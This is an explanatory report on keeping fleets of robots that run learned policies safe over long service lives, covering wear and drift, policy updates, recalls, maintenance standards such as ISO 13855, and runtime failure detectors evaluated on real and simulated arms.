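# Keeping robot fleets with learned policies safe over long service lives: drift, updates, recalls and retirement

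## What changes in a robot fleet after delivery

A robot fleet is a group of machines of one design that share software and rely on one organisation for support. Many newer fleets run on a learned policy, which is a model that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The model is trained on data or by trial and error. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well on the training examples, so nobody writes the policy line by line. The maker then copies the finished model into every machine.

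The maker can test a robot before delivery, but the robot keeps changing afterwards. Its parts wear, its owner gives it new work, and the maker may replace its policy every few weeks while the hardware stays in use for ten years or more. Keeping the fleet safe therefore means monitoring the robots in the field, testing and delivering each new policy, correcting defects that testing missed, and eventually retiring the robots.

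### An arm, a humanoid and a robotaxi

Robin, an arm in Amazon's warehouses, lifts parcels one at a time out of a heap that arrives on a conveyor. The hard part is choosing whether to take the biggest parcel first, since it offers the most surface for suction, or the one on top. Amazon trained a model on records of real picks to predict which grips will hold. The Chinese robotics newsletter 具身志 (2026) reports in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* that 93.73% of picks succeeded with the learned policy, against 92.28% with a conventional one.

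The Chinese company AgiBot makes humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, and sells them as general-purpose machines. One has demonstrated a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. Mitsubishi Estate uses others in its Tokyo headquarters, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities.

The three differ most in their operating domain, meaning the places, tasks and conditions in which the maker intends a machine to work. Robin's is narrow, since it handles parcels on a conveyor in indoor light. Waymo's is a set of streets, and the company keeps changing which streets are included. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in the autumn of 2026 the company was adding that area within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. A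 general-purpose humanoid's domain is the hardest to write down.

Even in a well-defined domain, a robot will meet some tasks it can't handle. Vulcan, a newer Amazon arm, picks items from the highest and lowest compartments of a shelf. 具身志 reports that it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempted picks between January and March 2025, but that about 19.4% of requests went to a person because the software couldn't find a workable plan. Handing those requests to a person is fairly safe, though the shelf has to make an extra trip.

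Drift is any change in a robot's hardware, surroundings or use that moves it away from the conditions in which the maker tested it. For example, a suction cup may harden, or a supplier may switch from cardboard boxes to plastic bags. Unlike an update, which is deliberate, drift can happen without anyone intending it. Most updates to these fleets now arrive over the air, meaning through a network rather than at a workshop.

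An update can cause a regression, where a robot starts to fail at something it previously did correctly. Regressions are easy to miss in average results. A new version of Robin's policy could raise the overall success rate by 1.5 percentage points and still make Robin drop flat envelopes that it lifted without trouble under the old version.

If delivered robots have a safety defect, the maker may have to run a recall, which is a formal, recorded campaign to correct or remove the affected products. The change that removes the defect, called the remedy, may be only new software. Makers supply fixes during a support period, which can end while the robot still works well.

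### Service lives and the pace of replacement

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, assumes twelve years of service when it estimates how many industrial robots are at work worldwide. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, put the average age of cars and light trucks on American roads at 12.8 years in 2025. Those vehicles are still in use, so many will be much older when their owners scrap them. COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, recommends that no more than a tenth of the scanners installed in hospitals be over ten years old. All three figures are around ten years or more, though they measure different things: an accounting assumption, an average age and a replacement target.

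*Bellum Longum et Desertum* (Tina, 2026) gives an insider's account of one long-lived warehouse robot, the R-CE, a squat drive unit for heavy loads. Kiva Systems, which Amazon later bought, was marketing it in 2007, and it entered service at Amazon in 2013. Amazon stopped producing it in 2015, the year its intended successor arrived, and many sites switched to the new model. The business line that handles awkward goods such as bags of dog food kept the R-CE, and Amazon kept supporting it. Its users therefore decided how long it stayed in service, even after a better model was available. Those users belonged to the same company as the maker, and an outside maker would have had even less say over when the robot was retired.

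Some robots have short service lives. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it in operations by 25 February 2026, according to a note added to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. According to the same note, the underlying technology will continue to support employees, so software can remain in use after the robot it first ran on is retired.

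The pace of policy replacement is harder to determine because operators seldom publish it. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) lists rapid model iteration among the capabilities that leading humanoid makers are now building. If a maker shipped a new version every four weeks, for example, a machine that worked for twelve years would run about 156 versions on a body that engineers qualified once.

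The twelve-year figure for humanoids is a guess based on other machines. AgiBot had produced 20,000 robots by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of that year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Because so much of its fleet is new, AgiBot can have little experience of how its robots age.

### How many machines are in service

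Waymo's fleet is the easiest to count because a recall notice states how many vehicles it covers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026, apparently the entire fleet. In October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave a round figure of 4,000 and reported the company's plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027.

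Amazon's fleet is far larger, but most of its robots do the simpler work of carrying things. Amazon announced its millionth robot with a network of more than 300 facilities. The arms that grasp goods or parcels numbered only in the thousands in October 2026, 具身志 reports, and Amazon expected to more than double that number over the year.

Shipment figures for humanoid robots are less certain. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total for the year so far above 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Estimates for the first half of the year vary widely. Counterpoint had over 22,000 and Smart Analytics Global had 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*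 (2026) noted. Counterpoint's series is probably the best available because it covers the whole world and runs through September, but it is still a market estimate. A company recalling robots needs their serial numbers and addresses, which shipment estimates don't include.

Shipments also overstate how many humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that manufacturing took 13% of the first-half total and warehousing and logistics 5%, together roughly 4,000 machines. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub. This matters for safety because a theme park, unlike a factory, cannot train everyone who comes near a robot.

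### What a test result covers

Safety evidence applies to one combination of hardware, software and operating domain, written here as (*h*, *s*, *d*). A maker who runs that combination *n* times without a dangerous failure can put an upper limit on its failure rate *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the machine fails dangerously less than about once in a thousand runs.

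The arithmetic assumes that future runs resemble the test runs. A different gripper changes *h*, a new policy changes *s*, and a new district changes *d*. After any of these changes, the machine or place in service differs somewhat from the one in the 3,000 test runs. Vulcan's 90.9% success rate applies to one arm with the software and stock of early 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it for the same arm after two years of updates.

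Evidence gathered on the old policy is still useful after an update, because a new policy trained by the same method on mostly the same data will usually behave much like the old one. But it is hard to judge how much to rely on that evidence. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on an edited line and retest those. Retraining may change numbers throughout a model, so the maker cannot narrow the retesting in the same way. A week spent teaching a robotaxi about roadworks might change how it treats cyclists. The maker cannot rule this out by reading the new model file and has to test the robotaxi around cyclists again.

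The number of combinations to verify as safe also grows after delivery. Waymo's recalled vehicles carry two generations of its driving system. If a gradual release puts two software versions on the road at once, across the five areas that Waymo was enlarging in October, there are already 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations of generation, software version and area. Wear adds more, since cars of the same generation don't stay identical for long.

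### One fault in every machine

Robots that run copies of the same policy share its mistakes. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault disables several units that people had treated as independent, and a failure caused by a flaw in a shared policy is an almost pure example.

In a fleet of 4,488 machines, a fault that each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying will affect four or five machines on average. If the fault arises separately in each machine, as a bad solder joint does, the number affected will almost never exceed a dozen. If the fault is in the shared policy, either all the machines have it or none do. For *N* machines and probability *p*, the variance in the number of faulty machines is *Np*(1 − *p*) when faults are independent and *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) when the machines share them, which is *N* times greater. Waymo's two recalls of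 November 2026 each appear to have covered every vehicle it had, across both generations of hardware.

A fault shared by every robot in a fleet usually doesn't make them all fail at once, because each fails only when it meets a trigger, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones. A larger fleet meets the trigger sooner. If one car would meet the arrangement once in ten years, a fleet of 4,488 cars will meet it about 449 times a year, or more than once a day, and a fleet of 20,000 will meet it 2,000 times a year. Some triggers affect many robots at the same time. A power cut that darkens the traffic signals of a whole city presents the same problem to every robotaxi there in the same minute, so a second robotaxi with the same policy is no backup for the first.

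Robots of different designs can share a model. HumanoidMegaHub reports that a single Amazon model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) already runs on 500 robots. Amazon has also introduced a model that it says improves how its entire fleet travels by 10%. A fault in the traffic plan could affect robots that are working properly.

Sharing a policy also has a large benefit, because an operator who learns from one incident can correct every machine with one software update. No factory could correct 4,488 bad solder joints that way. Whether the fleet gains or loses from sharing depends on how fast the operator notices the fault and how sure it can be that the correction is sound.

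### What older industries offer

Humanoid robotics has few settled practices of its own for keeping fleets safe after delivery. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Three older industries have practices it could borrow. In the car industry, a maker can correct a fleet remotely and quickly. Rivers reports that Waymo had addressed one of its two November defects in software before it filed the recall notice. A bad policy would spread just as quickly through the same channel. Medical device makers control changes, including through plans that a regulator approves in advance, and trace each device to the hospital that holds it. Advance approval works best when the maker can predict what a change will do, which it often cannot for a retrained policy. Technicians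 inspect the brakes, cables and gearboxes of industrial robots after a set number of hours, whether or not anything seems wrong. This can reveal a worn gearbox but not a gap in the policy's experience, such as never having encountered a plastic bag, because the arm looks no different.

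## How wear and changing surroundings make a working robot unsafe

A robot can lose a skill even when its software stays the same. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a two-armed research robot to open a pot, put in whichever vegetable a written command named, and close the pot again. At first their policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. When they repeated the test weeks later it did much worse, which they blamed on shifted wrist cameras and slight wear in a few joints. In the published test, the policy averaged 51 points out of 100. That score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier success rate, because it gives credit for partly finished tasks and half of the 24 trials included bowls the policy had never seen.

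Most experiments of this kind measure failed tasks, not injuries. Their success rates show how easily drift makes a policy fail, but the danger of a failure depends on what the robot is holding and who is near it. A crate dropped from a high shelf might hurt someone, while a dropped pepper would not.

### What changes in the machine and around it

As gear teeth wear, the gap between them, called backlash, widens. When a joint reverses direction, its motor turns through this gap before the arm follows, so the hand arrives late and slightly off target. A worn brake takes longer to stop the arm. If a joint sensor slips on its shaft, it gives the wrong angle, and the controller then holds the arm in the wrong place. If a small knock twists a camera mount by one degree, an object 60 cm away appears about 1 cm from its true position.

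Gripper pads wear smooth and lose their grip. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a simulation study of failure monitors, cut the friction of a gripper's fingers to a tenth of normal, and the policy failed 37% of its tasks. The researchers chose that level because it caused a failure rate close to 40%, so the result doesn't show how soon real pads would become a problem.

The surroundings change as well. A supplier introduces shinier packaging, a new skylight throws a bright patch across the conveyor, or someone moves a rack by half a metre. Before Christmas a warehouse may take on temporary staff who haven't learned where to stand.

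Owners also change what they ask of a robot. Adding a second shift keeps the motors hot, which weakens them, so a test on a cold robot may not predict how it performs later in the day. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) had a small five-joint arm attempt a lift 20 times in each condition, heating the motors by running the arm under load. It succeeded every time with cool motors, 15 times with the shoulder above 50°C, and 14 times when the wrist was hot too.

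A robot can fail at a new task even when its hardware is perfect. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots an instruction that named a different object in a familiar scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero because the policies tended to keep fetching the original object.

### New inputs and new right answers

Some drift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes what the policy observes. A parcel looks different under a new skylight, but the right way to grip it is the same. Other drift, called concept shift, changes which action is correct for a given observation. A street that becomes one-way may look much the same, but a turn that used to be correct is now dangerous.

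Changes in hardware or load often alter the correct action. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to move a box from the floor to a desk with a Franka arm, a common research robot. When they added metal pieces to the box, raising its weight from 90 g to 530 g, the success rate fell to zero. The arm still gripped the box but couldn't lift it, because the policy kept sending commands suited to a light box.

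The same group moved the policy to a second arm of the same model. The two arms dated from 2022 and 2024, respectively. Success over 50 attempts fell from 98% to 18%. When the researchers replayed one recorded motion on both arms, the hand strayed from the original path by 6.3 mm on the first arm and 32.6 mm on the second. Wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The result suggests that a fleet of one design can contain many slightly different machines. Training on data from many arms didn't solve the problem. On two tasks with a marker pen, a policy trained that way scored 80 and 84 percentage points below the group's own method.

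That method corrects for the hardware by using a small linear formula to convert the policy's desired motion into a command for the particular arm. The software fits the formula to about a minute of random arm movements and keeps adjusting it while the arm works. With this correction, Lee and colleagues reached 84% on the unfamiliar arm and 92% with the heavy box.

A shifted camera can change both the images a robot receives and the correct action for a given image. A large shift may produce images unlike any in the training data. If the shift is small, the images look ordinary but every object is a centimetre from where it appears to be, so a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar images might miss the problem.

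The remedy depends on the kind of drift. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a loose camera mount requires repair and recalibration, whereas repeated failures on a new shape of bottle cap may justify more training if the robot perceives the cap correctly. Retraining a policy to compensate for the loose mount would hide the fault, and the next bump could undo the benefit.

### How small errors compound

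A conventional industrial arm repeats a stored path. If its gearbox wears, the hand may land about 2 mm off on every cycle until someone corrects it. A learned policy chooses each movement from sensor readings, so an error in one step changes the input to the next. When the hand is 2 mm off, the wrist camera may have a view that the training data doesn't include, which makes a further error more likely.

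*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) contains a simple model of this process. A policy starts with an error rate of ε₀ per step, and each error adds *k* to the rate until the rate reaches 1 and every step is wrong. That takes (1 − ε₀)/*k* errors. If ε₀ is 1% and *k* is 11 percentage points, nine errors are enough. The first comes after 100 steps on average, but the other eight take only about 24 more. If wear doubles ε₀ to 2%, the first error comes after 50 steps on average.

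The model leaves out recovery, which makes it too pessimistic for some policies. Kim and colleagues saw two policies try again after a mistake. Another missed a bowl and still poured snack mix onto the table. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a similar failure in π0.5, a widely used policy from Physical Intelligence. After a bottle slipped from its grip and tipped over, the robot completed the insertion motion with an empty hand. A programmed arm would also continue, but engineers commonly add a sensor that stops the cycle when the gripper is empty.

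### Wear that the policy hides

Feedback can also help a worn robot. If a weak motor leaves the hand short of its target, the camera shows the gap and the policy commands more movement. The task still succeeds but takes a little longer.

Sagar and Senanayake tested learned policies on a simulated arm weakened to imitate hot motors, limited current and low voltage. OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, completed a lifting task in every trial under normal conditions and in 95% of trials with all three faults at a moderate level, but in only 10% with a stronger current limit alone. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 declined earlier. It succeeded in 93% of trials with moderate heat, 61% with heat and limited current, and 16% with all three faults.

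An operator who tracked only OpenVLA's success rate would have had almost no warning. The simulated faults aren't calibrated to any real arm, so they can't be converted into hours of service, but they show that the success rate can stay high while the remaining margin shrinks.

A policy that compensates better for wear could keep a robot useful for longer but also delay anyone noticing the wear. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) trains policies together with an estimator that compares recent commands with the robot's responses to infer each joint's remaining strength, from 1 for healthy to 0 for dead. With up to four of a simulated arm's seven joints weakened, an ordinary policy opened a cabinet drawer 59.6% of the time, a policy trained on weakened joints 64.8%, and a policy that also received the strength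 estimates 72.6%. An operator who recorded those estimates could still notice the wear. A joint whose estimate has fallen to 0.7 probably needs a technician even if every task still succeeds.

### Tests with moved cameras and altered scenes

Most of the large experiments use simulation, where researchers can change one thing at a time. In a set of tabletop tasks, Fei and colleagues altered seven factors, including the camera position, the arm's starting pose and the lighting. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same alterations to six newer models and ran each model through 10,030 trials three times. The table gives success rates (%) for two models from each study.

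| Model | Tested by | Unaltered | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 |

Lighting mattered much less than geometry for these four models. Robustness to camera movement has improved, since moving the camera lowered π0's score by 78 points and its successor π0.5's by only 26, though different groups ran the two tests. GR00T N1.7 still failed more than half the time when the starting pose changed.

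A camera on the wrist helps when the outside camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one fell to 16.8%. But the wrist camera can shift too, and a policy that relies on it then performs worse. In a master's thesis that used a real arm, Skrodelis (2026) found that moving the wrist camera did more harm than moving the shoulder camera, although the policy still worked with a different gripper. The cameras that had shifted on the robot with the pot were also wrist cameras.

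Training can remove much of this sensitivity. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that moving the cameras in a simulated benchmark lowered π0.5's score by 16 percentage points, but lowered the score of a policy designed for varying camera positions by less than one point. Precise work on real robots remains harder. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies with cameras in positions absent from the training data. On a task that required fine alignment between a gripper and a pair of headphones, ordinary training on several views led to 5 successes in 30 attempts, and the paper's own method led to 14. On a less delicate task with a laptop lid, the paper's method succeeded in all 30 attempts.

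Very small physical differences can also make a learned policy perform worse. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots learned to play video games on a physical controller. When researchers copied the policies to another robot built to the same design, performance dropped. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

Some robots, however, drift slowly. *AutoEval* (2025) describes an automatic test station whose small robot arms accept jobs day and night. The station gave similar results two months apart for two policies on three tasks. But the arms did light work and rested for 20 minutes every six hours, and two months is under 2% of a twelve-year service life.

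### How factories maintain robot arms

Factories have maintained programmed arms for decades, and the routine is fairly standard. The manufacturer's manual lists inspection intervals in running hours or months. At each inspection, the technician cuts the power, locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on, and supports the arm in case it drops. The technician then looks for frayed cables and leaking grease, rocks each joint to measure its backlash, and checks that each brake holds the arm against gravity.

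The technician then recalibrates the robot, especially after replacing a motor or gearbox. This involves moving each joint to a reference mark, resetting the sensor's zero, and bringing the tool to a known point to confirm the result. Next, the technician triggers a protective stop with the arm moving fast, heavily loaded and stretched out, and measures how long the arm takes to stop.

Technicians replace some parts at a fixed age and others when a measurement, such as backlash or motor current, crosses a limit (condition-based replacement). Before returning the robot to service, the technician tests the emergency stops and gate switches, runs the program at reduced speed, and records the work.

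Maintenance is dangerous because it brings people inside the robot's safety fence. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those deaths happened during maintenance. Inspecting robots more often therefore puts workers at more risk as well as costing more money, which favours checks that a robot can run with nobody near it.

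ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, divides responsibility between companies. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, according to the catalogue summary in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It requires the maker to design the robot safely, reduce risk and provide information for use. Part 2 concerns the integrator, which combines the robot with grippers, fences and other equipment into a working cell. It covers maintenance as well as commissioning, operation and decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The integrator must give the user an instruction handbook that explains the cell, its intended use and its limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The user mostly has to follow those instructions, and employers' duty to keep equipment safe comes more from workplace safety law than from the standard.

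Part 1 excludes service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not cover a humanoid that performs a tea ceremony at a theme park, even though the humanoid's gearboxes wear like those of a factory robot.

### When the stopping time grows

A related standard, ISO 13855, sets out how far from a dangerous machine to place a safeguard such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone crosses its beams. In the 2010 edition the basic formula was

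*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the required distance and *K* is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. *T* is the time from when the safeguard is triggered until the danger ends. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach past the safeguard before triggering it.

Suppose an arm has a *T* of 0.30 seconds when new, so *K* × *T* is 480 mm. If worn brakes raise *T* to 0.45 seconds, *K* × *T* becomes 720 mm. *C* is unchanged, so the light curtain has to stand 240 mm farther away. If nobody moves the curtain, a person who walks in can reach the danger zone 0.15 seconds before the arm stops.

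If there is no room to move the curtain, the operator can replace the brakes or run the arm more slowly. Suppose the electronics account for 0.10 seconds of *T* and braking originally took 0.20. Braking now takes 0.35 seconds, so the brakes slow the arm at 57% of the original rate. Limiting the arm to 57% of its old top speed would bring *T* back to about 0.30 seconds.

The 2024 edition gives the formula as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*, where *D*DS replaces *C*, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, describes *Z* as a supplement that can cover a decline in braking torque, so an engineer can allow for some wear in advance. Pilz also advises using the highest of ten readings when measuring *T* on a new machine. Those readings come from new brakes, so technicians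 need to repeat the measurement as the brakes age.

A learned policy complicates the stopping test. A programmed arm repeats known movements, so a technician can time stops from the worst of them, but a learned policy may extend the arm farther or move it faster when the robot encounters a new object. It is safer to measure stopping time at the limits that the separate safety controller enforces, even if the robot rarely reaches them.

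The formula also depends on assumptions about people. ISO (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Theme park visitors do run, jump and fall, and some are under 14.

### What a periodic inspection of a policy would involve

A policy's fit with its machine can deteriorate even though the policy file doesn't wear out. An inspection would have to check that fit on each machine separately, since two robot arms of the same model can differ as much as the pair that Lee and colleagues used.

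The easiest check tests the arm and cameras without running the policy. The robot replays a recorded motion while a technician or an external sensor measures how far the hand strays from the recorded path, and each camera photographs a fixed target to show whether the camera has moved. The replay would have revealed the mismatch before the policy attempted any task, because the mismatched arm deviated by 32.6 mm and the reference arm by only 6.3 mm.

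The policy would then perform a set of standard tasks. *CLIFT* used five to ten fixed layouts per task, because object placement, lighting and wear can change how hard a trial is. *AutoEval* shows that a station can run such trials and judge the results automatically, with about 96% accuracy.

A short test of this kind catches a collapse but can miss a slow decline. If a robot must succeed in all ten trials to pass, a healthy one with a 98% success rate would still fail 18% of the time, and one that had declined to 90% would pass 35% of the time. More trials would help, but no operator can repeat thousands of runs on every machine each month. A better option may be to make the trials harder, with warm motors and the heaviest permitted load, so that a policy that has been compensating for wear fails at the test station before it fails in service.

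No test station can reproduce every site, so someone also has to compare the packaging, lighting, layout and people at each site with the conditions in which the maker tested the robot. Records from daily work can help narrow down the cause of a failure. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any human intervention and the verified outcome. If a robot's measured responses match its commands and it fails only on one new kind of packaging, the policy probably needs more training. If its responses fall short on every task, a technician should examine the joints.

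Gearboxes wear with use, so running hours are a reasonable guide to when they need inspection. Cameras and surroundings can change suddenly, as when a knock shifts a camera or a supplier changes its packaging, so running hours are a poor guide to when to check them. An operator might therefore run the camera check at the start of every shift and after any collision, and repeat the standard tasks whenever the site changes.

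## Detecting failures on one robot and across the fleet

A robot may run thousands of tasks between inspections and can fail on any of them. Researchers have therefore developed software that monitors each run and raises an alarm while there is still time to stop, retry or call a person. The operator also has to notice when failures become more common across the fleet, which is seldom apparent from a single robot's records.

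### What a detector measures

A failure detector computes a score at each step of a run and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what goes into the score.

Many newer policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To do this, the model converts its inputs into long lists of numbers called features. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulation the features of failing runs often differ from those of successful runs in similar ways across tasks. Its detector, also called SAFE, is a small neural network that receives the features at each step and outputs a value between 0 and 1. One version adds these values into a score that rises as signs of trouble accumulate. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

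SAFE learns from recordings that people have labelled as successes or failures. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, point out that labelling a whole run as a failure includes the first seconds, when the robot was still working normally. The alarm may then come too early or too late. They instead labelled the moment of failure, but only in the runs where a first version of their detector was least certain. This improved detection in simulation.

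The policy's planned movements can also help detect failures. A policy typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the policy π0 planned 50 movements at a time and carried out 5. If overlapping plans disagree sharply, the policy is probably unstable. The STAC method samples many plans at every step and measures how much the overlapping parts shift. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) that this took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, too slow for controlling an arm. Ma and colleagues compare single plans, which is much faster, and also measure the size of the movements, since a stuck robot barely moves and an unstable one may thrash about.

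A policy can also make steady, consistent movements that accomplish nothing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks the planned movements and also uses a vision-language model, a general model that takes images and text, to judge whether the task is progressing. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model on surgical tasks. It caught only about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% or 16.2% of successful runs, depending on the camera.

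Xu and colleagues' own detector, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure, which is useful because nobody can list every way a robot might drop something. Of the several scores they tried, the most consistent came from a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation usually converts into values farther from zero, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

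Other detectors predict what will happen next. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a compressed version of what the cameras will show after a planned movement, and to estimate the risk of failure before the robot moves. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Replacing the planned movements with ones from another run of the same task lowered balanced accuracy in simulation from 76% to 67%, so the prediction depends on the plan. *Foresight* (2026) uses a similar model for long tasks and requires only a record of whether each whole task succeeded.

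### Setting the threshold from past successes

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Huang and colleagues used a simple form of it. For each task, they collected 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a new run also succeeds and comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of crossing the threshold.

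With *N* successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak score ranked ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the lowest. The lowest false-alarm limit that *N* runs can support is 1/(*N* + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 successful runs. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a version of this method with a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

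This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have collected. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 peaks fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, in which case the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. A fleet that shares one threshold would then have this higher rate on every robot.

A fleet-wide average can also hide differences between robots. If 95% of the robots raise false alarms on 0.5% of good runs and the rest on 10.5%, the fleet meets a 1% limit, but a few sites get false alarms on about one in ten good runs.

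The guarantee assumes that the order of the runs carries no information, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Drift breaks this assumption because, after a camera slips or a supplier changes its packaging, new runs differ systematically from those used to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues saw the effect on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced a white or grey cloth with a green one. With thresholds from the original scene, some detectors flagged most runs as failures, including many that succeeded. Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

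An update can have the same effect. A retrained policy produces different features, so a detector such as SAFE probably needs new training and a new threshold after each update. A fleet that completes 100,000 tasks a day could collect 999 successful runs in about 15 minutes, but it would have to deploy the new policy first.

Calibrating on more varied conditions helps. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate SAFE. This raised F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. For π0 on a physical arm, F1 averaged over a range of alarm levels rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But labeling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

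### Results on physical robots

Gu and colleagues had a Franka arm attempt 13 tasks, from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each. On tasks it had trained on, SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 87% of the time. On three tasks held out of training, it did so 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Poor detection on new tasks is a serious weakness for a general-purpose humanoid, whose owner will keep giving it new ones.

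FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the two-armed robot. Those averages use the best of several scores in each case, so an operator choosing one score in advance would probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

Liu and colleagues compared detectors on the same recordings of a robot running the policy π0.5. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy (%). The FAIL-Detect row uses the noise-based score, and FIPER combines how unfamiliar the observations are with uncertainty about the next movement.

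| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61.3 | 72.1 | 54.6 |
| FAIL-Detect | 65.0 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| FIPER | 51.3 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| SAFE | 68.8 | 89.2 | 68.1 |
| ReAP | 71.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

ReAP came first or tied for first on every task, and its prediction added only 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needed for each plan. But a balanced accuracy of 80% could mean catching 80% of failures while interrupting 20% of successful runs. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on recordings of the same three tasks, so these results don't show how it would handle a new task.

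Huang and colleagues reported higher detection rates in a narrower setting, using a da Vinci surgical robot adapted for research. They trained a model on how the camera view normally changes after each movement. With the wrist camera, their detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures, on average about a second after each began, and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. Half of the tasks were simulated. The two physical tasks were pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt. On these, the detector caught 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 successful runs, though 40 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

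The researchers caused most of the failures themselves, for example by opening the gripper. The detector caught 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the 90 failures that arose naturally. It caught 46.2% of all failures with a fixed camera overlooking the workspace.

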